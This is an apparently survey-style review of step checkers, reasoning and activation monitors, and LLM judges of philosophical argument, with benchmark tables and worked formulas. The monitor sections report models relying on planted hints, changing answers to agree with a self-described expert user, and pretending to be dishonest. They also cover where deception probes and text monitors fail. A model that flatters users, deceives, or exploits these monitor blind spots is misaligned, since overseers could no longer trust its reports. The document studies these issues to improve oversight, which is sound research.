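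Subject and difficulty can also change together. The biology questions in the mixed benchmark may be harder or easier to check than its mathematics questions, so the graded checker's drop from 47.5 to 21.9 can't be attributed to subject alone. The comparison of mathematics with economics and health in Zeng and colleagues' data is better evidence, though it matches subjects by how hard the questions were to answer, which may differ from how hard the solutions are to check.

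Step checkers may fail on new subjects partly because they approve steps too readily. Keeping PRM800K's three marks instead of reducing them to two raised F1 on logic from 8.8 to 22.4 without any new data, while F1 on the benchmark's mathematics questions stayed the same. On Omni-MATH, the two-class checker approved 86% of correct solutions and found 30% of first errors, while the checker that kept three marks approved 57% and found 50%. If the two-class checker is similarly lenient on logic, changing its approval threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy.

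### Scoring steps or whole answers

If step labels are hard to get outside mathematics, developers could score whole answers instead. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, compared the two approaches using the training data from Zeng and colleagues. They trained step and whole-answer scorers in two versions, one that returns a score directly and one that first writes out its reasons. The table shows the accuracy of the answer each scorer picked out of 16 by Llama-3.1-8B, over all 14 subjects:

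| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Majority voting | 57.2% |
| Whole answer, direct score | 65.4% |
| Steps, direct score | 65.6% |
| Whole answer, written reasons | 70.0% |
| Steps, written reasons | 64.3% |
| At least one of the 16 is right | 86.1% |

Among scorers that answer directly, without writing out their reasons, those that score each step had beaten those that score the whole answer in mathematics. Across 14 subjects, the two did equally well, and the whole-answer scorer that writes out its reasons beat both. All the scorers had been trained on these subjects, so unfamiliarity can't explain why step scoring lost its advantage.

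Lee and colleagues partly blame the length of solutions. If a checker approves each correct step 97% of the time, independently of the others, a correct four-step solution passes 89% of the time and a correct 20-step solution only 54%. They also prove that a step checker's error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while a whole-answer scorer's error stays bounded. But the proof assumes much of its conclusion, namely that random variation in the whole-answer scorer's error doesn't grow with length. In the measurements, both step checkers fell well behind the whole-answer scorers at telling right answers from wrong ones as solutions got longer. Only one of them clearly gained less over majority voting in subjects with longer solutions. The correlation between that gain and average solution length was −0.61 for the step checker that writes reasons and −0.06 for the direct one.

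Another explanation is that solutions sometimes recover from mistakes. In the mathematics benchmark that Lee and colleagues used, 15% of solutions contain a wrong step but end in the right answer, and the step checkers did especially badly on these. A developer who only wants right answers should accept such solutions. In medicine, however, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that a correct answer reached through flawed reasoning can harm patients, so a checker may be right to reject it. Because the comparison counts only final answers, it is biased towards whole-answer scorers when used to test which method judges reasoning better.

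Wrong step labels are probably a bigger problem outside mathematics, where a language model has to supply them. When Lee and colleagues flipped some of PRM800K's labels at random, the direct step checker's accuracy fell sharply. The step checker that writes reasons was less affected, but its training data lost many of the long solutions because the researchers kept only written critiques that matched the step labels.

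Step labels may not be essential even for finding errors. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) found that reward models trained only on final answers agreed more closely with step labels than with final-answer labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trained step checkers on solutions from the 14 MMLU-Pro subjects. F1 for finding the first error was 49.5 with step labels and 46.0 with only final-answer labels. Neither checker was very good, since both wrongly faulted more than 60% of the solutions labelled error-free.

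### Why mathematics checkers fail elsewhere

One possible reason is that other subjects contain kinds of errors that are rare in mathematics. Lee and Hockenmaier, in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, sort the criteria for a good step into factuality, validity, coherence and utility. A checker trained on mathematics gets much more practice with validity than with factuality, because most wrong steps in mathematics don't follow from earlier ones, and few solutions depend on facts from outside the problem.

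Zeng and colleagues had a language model insert 73,829 wrong steps into correct solutions, including false facts, unwarranted assumptions and misreadings of the question. Adding these steps to the checker's training data brought no significant improvement overall. However, that data already included natural errors from all 14 subjects, so the experiment doesn't show whether the inserted errors would help a checker trained only on mathematics.

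Some steps are also impossible to judge alone. In a law problem from the data of Lee and colleagues, a neighbour testifies that an injured man "always crosses the street outside the crosswalk", and in one step of the solution this is classed as evidence of a habit. That is right only if the behaviour was as regular as the law requires. In algebra, the preceding lines usually contain what a checker needs. Researchers could measure how much this matters by showing a checker each step alone, then with the steps before it, then with the whole solution, and comparing how much the extra context helps in each subject. None of these studies ran that test.

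The evidence on subject knowledge is more direct but mixed. Zeng and colleagues trained a general Llama model on PRM800K, the same labels used to train Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM. The Llama checker gained less than the Qwen checker in mathematics (3.0 points against 4.8) but more in the nine subjects furthest from mathematics (0.9 against 0.4). After training on all 14 subjects, a checker built on the Qwen mathematics model did worse than one built on Llama. The researchers attribute this to the Qwen model's weaker general knowledge.

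Pisano and Navigli's results suggest that checkers lack more than subject knowledge. They added synthetic planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or moving cargo, to PRM800K. In these puzzles, a program can determine whether each action is allowed and brings the goal closer. A Llama checker's F1 rose from 24.0 to 35.5 in medicine and from 25.0 to 36.6 in biology, although the puzzles contain no medicine or biology. Pisano and Navigli suggest that the puzzles taught the checker to check whether a step's preconditions hold, but the puzzles may instead have just made it more likely to report errors. Synthetic problems alone may also not be enough to make a good checker. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), training on 20,000 synthetic symbolic examples raised F1 on mathematics from 4.1 to 19.2, which is still low.

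When the labelling model lacks knowledge or misses a false statement, its mistakes can pass into the training data. One law solution used by Lee and colleagues includes the claim that the Good Samaritan law protects people from liability for failing to help, when such laws typically protect people who do help. The model that wrote the critique stated the law correctly but approved the step because the solution correctly rejected that answer option. The final answer was also right, so the critique passed the filter and was used as a training example of good checking.

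## Monitors that read a model's reasoning or activations

Monitors sometimes check for errors in reasoning, as step checkers do, but more often they check for something like lying. Developers build monitors in three main ways, which differ in how much the monitor learns from labelled examples.

### What each monitor learns from labels

An instructed monitor is a language model that reads the reasoning and a description of a property, then judges whether the property is present. It needs no training examples, but developers often use labelled data to choose its instructions. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried four sets of instructions with each of six models and chose among them using labelled samples from four of their six test datasets. The choice made a large difference, especially for small models. On a new subject,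 the chosen instructions may fit badly, or the model may not know enough to apply them.

A fine-tuned monitor is a language model with a new final layer that outputs a score. Training on labelled texts can adjust the whole network, so the monitor can learn subtle signs of the property it is meant to detect, but also any shortcut in the training data. McKenzie and colleagues found that these monitors varied a lot between training runs.

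A probe leaves the monitored model unchanged and learns only a short list of weights. The simplest kind averages the model's activations over all the tokens of a text, which gives a list of numbers $a$, and computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b),$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each number, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1. The monitored model has already computed the activations, so a probe costs very little to run. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that theirs needs about a millionth of the computation of a language-model monitor.

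### How a probe can learn the topic

Suppose a developer trains a probe to detect flawed arguments, and two numbers in the model's activations are relevant. The first is 4 for texts about nuclear power and 0 for texts about school uniforms. The second is 1 for flawed arguments and 0 for sound ones. In the training data, every flawed argument is about nuclear power and every sound one is about school uniforms.

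Both numbers predict the label perfectly. Standard training keeps the weights small, so the probe relies mostly on the number that varies more, which is the topic. With weights of 0.8 for topic and 0.2 for flaws, and $b = -1.7$, the probe gives flawed arguments about nuclear power a score of 0.85 and sound ones about uniforms 0.15. It would classify more data of the same kind correctly. But it gives a sound argument about nuclear power 0.82 and a flawed one about uniforms 0.18, so it misclassifies both.

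Finding out what a trained probe has learned can be hard. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell deductive, inductive and abductive questions apart, taking each type from a different dataset. The probe was 100% accurate, but its accuracy fell to chance when they removed from the activations whatever a linear model could predict from the source dataset, the number of answer options and the response length. They conclude that the probe had detected only format.

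That conclusion is too strong. Each dataset supplied exactly one type of question, so removing the differences between datasets also removed the average differences between types. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the probe had detected the type of reasoning. Separating the two explanations would require questions of all three types from every dataset.

### Measuring a monitor with AUROC

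Studies of monitors mostly report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with the property being monitored scores above a randomly chosen case without it. Suppose a monitor gives three deceptive answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four honest answers scores of 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The deceptive answer scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs, so AUROC is about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means the monitor scores the honest answer higher in almost every pair.

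Like pairwise accuracy, AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. If every score halved on a new topic, AUROC would still be 0.83, but a monitor that raises an alarm at 0.5 would go from catching two deceptive answers to catching none. A good AUROC on a new topic therefore doesn't guarantee that the old alarm threshold still works.

### Three monitors on the same task

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared all three kinds of monitor. The researchers gave a small language model questions with a hint, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably 1020. They had trained the model to rely on hints, because it did not do so consistently by itself. Each monitor had to detect when the hint had changed the model's answer, without seeing what the model would have answered otherwise.

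The trained monitors learned from maths word problems (GSM8K) or common-sense questions (ECQA). Ferreira and colleagues then tested them on new questions from the same collection and on a different collection of the same general kind (SVAMP for maths and SIQA for common sense). The table gives AUROC for a model that writes out its reasoning, with the home figures calculated from the changes they report:

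| Monitor | Maths: home | Maths: new dataset | Common sense: home | Common sense: new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed language model | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The instructed monitor is a useful control because it was not trained on either collection. Its score fell by 0.05 on the new common-sense questions, about as much as the scores of the two trained monitors, so hint-reliance was probably just harder to detect there. These results give little sign that training on one dataset left a monitor unfit for another. But the monitors were not tested on a move from maths to common sense, which would have been a larger change.

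The probe's performance dropped more on a model that reasons in activations instead of words. On common-sense questions, its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.74. Because this model writes no reasoning for an instructed monitor to read, the same control could not be used.

### What written reasoning can reveal

The text monitors did much better on maths because the written reasoning often revealed that the model had relied on a hint. When a hint had changed the model's answer, the answer contradicted the last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. On common-sense questions, the model left its chosen option out of its reasoning in 26% of hint-reliant cases and 7% of others. Several lines of reasoning can plausibly support the same common-sense answer, so the text contains less evidence of whether the model relied on the hint.

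Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, derive a limit that applies to any monitor of written reasoning. Let $X$ be the request, $Z$ the written reasoning and $Y$ the property. The mutual information $I(Y;Z \mid X)$ is the average amount by which reading $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who has already read $X$. If $\delta$ is the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by reading the reasoning as well as the request, then

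$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z \mid X)}.$$

For example, if an ideal monitor has a 50% chance of being right from the request alone, and always a 60% chance after reading the reasoning, then the reasoning carries about 0.02 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). The formula allows a gain of up to 20 percentage points, while the true gain is 10. If the reasoning carries no information about the property, no monitor gains anything by reading it.

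Real monitors fall short of the ideal for two reasons. They may predict the model's output poorly from its reasoning (the information gap), or misjudge whether a given output has the property being monitored for (elicitation error). For instance, a monitor that knows no tax law might follow a model's reasoning to its recommendation without realising that the recommendation is illegal. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models.

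The analysis assumes that the property being monitored depends only on the request and the final output, so it doesn't cover cases where a bad argument reaches a right answer. If the property is the soundness of the written argument, the monitor has access to the whole argument, so a failure would come from its judgement or its knowledge of the subject.

### Probes for truth and deception on other data

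Probes for truth seem to work well on new subjects when little else changes. *Rift* (2026) trained separate probes to detect lies about geography, science and history, using 12 facts from each subject. Every probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the other two subjects. However, the lies all followed one template, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned it.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of statements, covering definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind of statement had an AUROC above 0.95 on that kind and also worked well on the other four.

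Changes in wording can hurt performance more. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes on some early layers were nearly perfect on simple factual statements but reversed true and false on negated ones, with an AUROC near 0. Probes on middle layers did not have this problem, but a developer who tested only on simple statements would have had no reason to prefer them. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that deception probes were fragile after standard training, but that training on varied writing styles gave an average AUROC of about 0.98 on unseen styles.

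The probes in the study by Ying and colleagues failed when the kind of lying changed. Their AUROC was about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. It was also about 0.55 when the model was told to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as a lie. The second case is largely a standard shift, since the statements are ordinary but the labels are reversed. A probe trained on those reversed labels had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

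A probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on each of them. One set of weights can therefore work for all of them, which in Ben-David's terms means that the joint error $\lambda$ is small. But the training data included every kind of lying in the test, so this result doesn't show that varied training helps a probe detect a new kind. Ying and colleagues warn that new forms of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

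They also found that a measure of similarity between two probes' weights explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred. The measure is less useful for predicting failures, because calculating it requires a probe trained on labeled examples from the new data.

### A probe for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's response could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations. The six test datasets came from outside sources and included medical notes and posts about mental health, so both the subject and the writer differed from training. GPT-4o labelled all the data, so the labelling standard stayed roughly the same. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about as good as medium-sized language-model monitors, though the largest instructed models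 did better.

The test was easier than real use, because the researchers left out ambiguous conversations and made half of each dataset high-stakes. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 of them and wrongly flag 99 others. That could be acceptable for a first filter that uses little compute and passes the conversations it flags to a better monitor.

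Some of the probe's errors came from single words. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not the same message without the word "emergency". Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the same source as a test dataset improved the probe, and with enough of them it beat the best instructed monitor.

### A general reader of activations

A probe works only for the question it was trained on, so a new question needs new labels. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to answer plain-English questions about another model's activations. An oracle's input contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether a text is positive. At each placeholder, the researchers rescale one of the monitored model's activation vectors to the length of the oracle's own activation vector, then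 add the two.

The training data had about a million examples. Some were yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, some were questions about the instructions the monitored model had received, and the rest had the oracle predict nearby words in the text. Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on seven other classification datasets. The oracles did clearly better than untrained models, which scored close to chance. More varied training also helped without more data. Replacing part of a 400,000-example training set with word-prediction examples improved most results.

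The new tasks included identifying the topic of a news story and the language of a text. An oracle could do both by recovering a few of the original words, so success is weak evidence that it could recognise a bad argument. The oracles also often guess wrong and answer even when their confidence is low, so they are risky to use as monitors without a separate check.

### Monitoring the quality of reasoning

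Four of these nine studies measure truth or deception. The other five measure high stakes, reliance on a hint, the type of reasoning a question calls for, cheating on a task, and a mixture of text properties. None of the nine measures the quality of reasoning. Two other studies do, and monitors did poorly in both.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, used a jury of three language models to label analyses of security flaws in code as correct, partially correct or incorrect. They gave it the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer. The jury's labels were right for 42% of 59 analyses by one model, while always answering "correct" would have been right for 53%. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance, but the jury was clearly not much help.

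The jury was also too lenient. Three models produced 34 incorrect analyses between them, and the jury labelled only 4 of these as incorrect. One analysis it accepted contained the false claim that a null character inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. The functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character, so the copy fits. Two human experts agreed with each other much more closely (a kappa of 0.56) than the jury agreed with either (about 0.15), so unclear labels don't explain the jury's failure.

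Reading activations instead of text may not help much. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained probes to predict whether a model's reasoning on a hard maths problem would end in the right answer. The probes had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using only eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for one model and 0.77 for the other.

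The probe was worst at catching the errors a step checker is meant to find. For the larger model, it missed 81% of the wrong solutions in which a single step had ruined a promising attempt, compared with 47% of those in which the model could still have recovered. No single probe located the step that ruined the attempt more accurately than a rule based only on the length of the solution.

Neither study trained a monitor of reasoning quality on one subject and tested it on another. Researchers could use the step labels that Zeng and colleagues collected for 14 subjects to run a leave-one-topic-out test comparing a probe with a classifier that uses only simple text features. If the probe stayed accurate on unseen subjects while the classifier became less accurate, that would be evidence that activations contain a signal of bad reasoning that does not depend on the subject.

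## Judges of philosophical and strategic argument

The dataset by Cooper and colleagues consists of questions with no answer key and no agreed method for settling them, such as whether people have free will. The researchers call these conceptual questions and think people can still make progress on them by debating arguments. Many subjects mix conceptual questions with other kinds. The study of voting, for example, includes the mathematical question of whether a set of requirements contradicts itself and the conceptual question of which requirements a voting rule ought to meet.

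### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues propose rating the arguments about a conceptual question without judging which conclusion is right. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that a particular objection to it is a good one. The researchers point out that few big philosophical debates have been settled, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important.

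They also expect raters to agree more when they judge an argument in context and on one quality at a time. A single score would hide how two objections to utilitarianism differ, for example. The objection that it struggles with infinite amounts of value is hard to dispute but not very central to the theory, while the objection that people's moral judgements depend on more than consequences is more central but relies on intuition.

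Their dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), pairs a text that takes a position with a critique of it. Experts then give the critique seven ratings from 0 to 1:

| Rating | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique states is true |
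| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can work out what the critique means |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique contributes nothing to its argument |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

Raters choose the overall rating by starting from centrality multiplied by strength, which measures how far the critique refutes the position. For example, one position is that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is good because voters can be honest without thinking strategically. One critique of it is that a voter who likes two candidates almost equally still has to decide whether voting for both would hurt her favourite. Emery Cooper, the main rater, gave this critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength. The product is about 0.34, and her overall rating was 0.35.

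The rating guide also includes rules that reasonable people could dispute. A critique gets no credit for strength by reporting that most philosophers reject the position. A critique that refutes only one of two equally plausible readings of a position should get a very low score. A judge that matches these ratings has therefore learned this particular standard, and a philosophy teacher might prefer a different one.

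### Who wrote the critiques

The first paper on LMCA covers 442 positions and 951 critiques. The largest group of positions, 168, came from books, and 108 came from magazines, blogs and online forums. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques.

The researchers used their best automated judges to help choose many of the model-written critiques. They generated a large number, had the judges rate them all, and looked for the ones the judges disagreed on most. They also took some that the judges rated highly, whether rightly or wrongly, and made the final selection by hand. This makes the dataset harder for automated judges, but it probably also adds many weak critiques that look good. The raters didn't see who had written a critique, but they could often tell when a language model had.

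*Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)* announced an early version of LMCA. It reports that some ratings took more than 30 minutes and that only a small minority of the items concerned AI safety or decision theory, the subjects the researchers cared about most. By August 2026, LMCA had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Cooper had rated all but 16 of the critiques.

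### A mistake about "is" and "ought"

One position in LMCA is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think is impossible. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique's objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. The premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to do, so it could be true even if he had no such duty.

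A better critique points out that the second premise already contains an "ought". If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then whenever she believes that someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. That is a moral claim, so the argument didn't start from facts alone. The same experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Claude Opus 4, a 2025 language model, gave the first critique an overall rating of 0.9. It correctly wrote that the premise is grammatically descriptive and reports a belief. The critique fails for this reason, but the model went on to claim that the belief brings an "ought" into the premise anyway, and called this a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking very much. The model may also have matched the critique to a familiar objection without checking whether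 that objection applied.

These two critiques make a good test pair because they share a topic and an opening sentence. A scorer can't tell them apart by subject or fluency. However, the better one is much longer, so a scorer that always picked the longer critique would still be correct.

### Measuring errors in ranking

The main measure in the first paper is weighted pairwise ranking error. It compares critiques of the same position and counts a mistake more heavily when the human ratings are further apart. Let $h_i$ and $h_j$ be the human overall ratings of two critiques, with $h_i > h_j$, and let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the judge's ratings. The loss for the pair is

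$$\ell_{ij} = (h_i - h_j) \times \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } m_i > m_j \\ \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if } m_i = m_j \\ 1 & \text{if } m_i < m_j. \end{cases}$$

The researchers average this loss over all pairs of critiques of one position, then over positions.

Suppose the human ratings of three critiques are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the judge puts the best one first but swaps the other two. It ranks two of the three pairs correctly, and the penalty for the third is the difference in ratings, $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$. The error for this position is the average over the three pairs, $0.4/3 \approx 0.13$. The penalty for swapping two critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 would be only 0.02, which is sensible because such a small difference may be noise.

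The error depends on how widely the human ratings are spread. In this example, guessing would give an average error of 0.27, and ranking every pair the wrong way round would give 0.53. Many positions in LMCA have critiques of similar quality, so guessing gives an average error of only 0.173 on LMCA as a whole, and an error of 0.13 would be a rather weak result.

Comparing critiques only within a position also means that a judge can't score well just by recognising topics that attract good critiques, and that its score doesn't depend on whether it is generally harsh or generous. This is useful for comparing models but hides how inaccurate their ratings can be. When the researchers measured the squared error of the overall ratings instead, only a few leading models did better than giving every critique the dataset's average rating, a little over 0.3.

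### How general models ranked the critiques

Cooper and colleagues gave more than 40 language models a short description of a good critique, with no examples, and compared their rankings with Cooper's. The test covered 855 or so pairs over 255 positions. These are some of the results, with 95% intervals of roughly ±0.02:

| Judge | Weighted pairwise ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
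| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.168 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

The ranking broadly matches the models' general capability. The researchers had thought it might not, because training a model to please users, or to be cautious about unusual ideas, could make it a worse judge of philosophy. If such training did have that effect, greater general ability outweighed it. GPT-5's error was a little under half that of random ratings, so even the best model tested often disagreed with Cooper.

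### Whether extended thinking helps

Developers train some language models to reason at length before they answer. The first paper compares ten pairs of models that differ mainly in whether they use this extended thinking. Extended thinking lowered the ranking error in six pairs, raised it in three and made no difference in one. The changes ranged from a fall of 0.015 to a rise of 0.014, and averaged a fall of about 0.001.

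Cooper and colleagues had expected longer reasoning to help. Their best guess is that developers train extended thinking mainly on mathematics and code, where they can check answers, and that this training doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. That would fit the poor results in law and philosophy of step checkers built for mathematics.

But all the models had instructions to think step by step, so those without extended thinking could still write out their reasons before giving a rating. The comparison therefore shows that extended thinking added little to ordinary written reasoning, but it doesn't show how much written reasoning itself helps. No pair included GPT-5 or o3-pro, the top-ranked models.

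*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* later did compare ratings made with and without written reasoning. Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model, had a ranking error of 0.108 when it rated immediately and 0.100 when it reasoned first. For the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, the error fell from 0.065 to 0.050, almost a quarter. The test was small and had no reported margins of error, so the difference between the two models may be due to chance. Still, it suggests that the first paper's result shouldn't be read as evidence that reasoning is useless for judging philosophy.

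### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader score for language models, 60% of which comes from LMCA. Another 20% comes from ACCoRD, which checks whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent with one another. For example, a model should never rate two things as more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. The last 20% comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions that involve copies of the decision-maker or accurate predictions of its behaviour.

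As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6 out of 100, with a 95% interval of ±2.1. The researchers estimate that the best achievable score is about 91. They expect a perfect judge to score about 85 on LMCA, because the human ratings are noisy, and about 100 on the other two parts. The weighted average is $0.6 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 100 = 91$.

Opus 5's score of 73.6 is an overall score that combines LMCA with two other parts. Its LMCA score must be at least 56, which is what it would be if Opus 5 had full marks on the other two. The overall score can therefore be a poor guide to how well a model judges arguments. DTBench in particular no longer separates the best models very well, since Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of its questions correctly.

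The index also scores models on LMCA differently from the first paper. Epoch AI, which republishes the results, says the score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average expert ratings, multiplied by 100.

| | First paper | LMCA score in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Weighted pairwise ranking error | Correlation × 100 |
| Better scores are | Lower | Higher |
| Random ratings get | 0.173 | About 0 |
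| Human ratings | Cooper's | Average of the experts' |
| Critiques compared | Only those of the same position | Apparently all of them together |

The correlation and the ranking error can't be converted into each other. A correlation can include positions that have only one critique, which the ranking error has to leave out. But if the correlation covers all the critiques together, a judge could raise it just by recognising which positions or writers tend to get high ratings.

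### How far the experts agree

Predicting expert ratings of philosophical arguments would be of little use if the ratings were mostly personal taste. The first paper checks whether they are with a second measure, which also allows it to compare critiques of different positions. For a reasonably clear critique, the absolute error in the overall rating gets half the weight in the loss. Errors in the other ratings share the other half, with centrality and strength combined into their product. Claude Opus 4's ratings of the weak critique about Aunt Dahlia differed from Cooper's by 0.9 on the overall rating, 0.9 on the product and 1.0 on correctness, so its loss was $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 1.0 = 0.73$.

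On this measure, other experts were closer to Cooper's first ratings than the best model was:

| Expert | Critiques also rated by Cooper | Expert's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The researchers also had at least four people rate the same 52 critiques and then spend seven to eight hours discussing their disagreements. They told the raters to change a rating only in response to a specific point, not just because others disagreed. Most large disagreements were about what a position or critique meant, and discussion resolved nearly all of them. In one case, raters largely agreed on a critique's strength even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was correct.

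This is decent evidence that people can judge arguments more consistently than conclusions. But the raters worked on the project together or had ties to it, and they discussed their ratings with each other. A group of philosophers with different training might agree with them less.

Some disagreements also remained after the discussion. One position is that lack of money doesn't reduce people's freedom, only their ability to use it, because only interference by others can make someone unfree. A critique of this position is that someone born without legs is just as unfree to walk as someone whose government removed their legs at birth. Cooper gave this critique an overall rating of 0.35, while the other three raters gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. How good it is depends partly on how convincing one finds the comparison. A judge that learned to predict Cooper's ratings perfectly would rate this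 critique much lower than the other three raters did.

### Training a judge on expert ratings

The general models in these tests were not trained on LMCA's ratings. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* used those ratings to fine-tune Qwen 3.6-27B. The researchers trained the judge to answer with only a single digit from 0 to 9, because training it to write good reasons would have required examples of good reasons, and LMCA contains mostly numbers and few comments.

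The judge's rating is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability it gives each one. If it gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, its rating is 7.1. The same critique always gets the same rating, so the judge only needs to be run once per critique.

Training only on this average would have a flaw. For a critique that deserves 4.5, the judge could give a probability of one half to 0 and one half to 9, which has the right average but makes no sense as a judgement. The researchers instead set a target probability for every digit, using a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on the expert's rating. With the expert's rating converted to a point $\mu$ on the digit scale and $s$ as the width of the curve, the target for digit $k$ and the loss are

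$$q_k = \frac{e^{-(k-\mu)^2/2s^2}}{\sum_{j=0}^{9} e^{-(j-\mu)^2/2s^2}}, \qquad L = -\sum_{k=0}^{9} q_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the judge gives to digit $k$. If $\mu$ is 5 and $s$ is 1, the target is about 40% for 5, 24% each for 4 and 6, and 5% each for 3 and 7. The judge loses little by answering 6 and a lot by answering 9. This suits ratings that are themselves uncertain.

The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five different ways and trained a separate judge on each split for three epochs. All five trained judges had a lower ranking error than the original model. On average, training closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8.

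For one of the five splits, the researchers also trained a judge for twelve epochs. They set aside a quarter of the training positions to monitor its progress, which left 262 critiques to train on instead of 343. These are the ranking errors on the test set, in English and in a Mandarin translation:

| | Before training | After three epochs | After twelve epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
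| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

Longer training (twelve epochs) cut the error by about half, even with fewer critiques. That is a large gain from a few hundred ratings, so the original model probably already had much of the relevant ability and mainly had to learn to use it. But this result comes from one split, and the other four could turn out differently.

### Learning to reject polished nonsense

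Most of the improvement came from recognising weak critiques. The researchers looked at 100 test critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

| Writer | Critiques | Original model's average rating | Original model rated 0.9 or higher | Trained judge rated 0.9 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The original model's ratings were much too high, especially for critiques written by other language models. It may have rated fluent, confident writing as good argument. The selection of critiques for LMCA could also explain part of the difference, since the researchers used automated judges to pick some of the model-written ones and kept some because those judges overrated them.

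The zeros in the last column are weak evidence that the trained judge improved, because a judge that only became harsher and never rated anything 0.9 or higher would produce the same zeros. To rule this out, the table would also need to show how many good critiques the trained judge still rated highly. The ranking error is better evidence of improvement because becoming harsher would not by itself lower it.

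More seriously, Cooper and colleagues suspected that their data let a judge take a shortcut by recognising who wrote a critique. A judge that learned to prefer the researchers' own style would improve the ranking without understanding the arguments any better.

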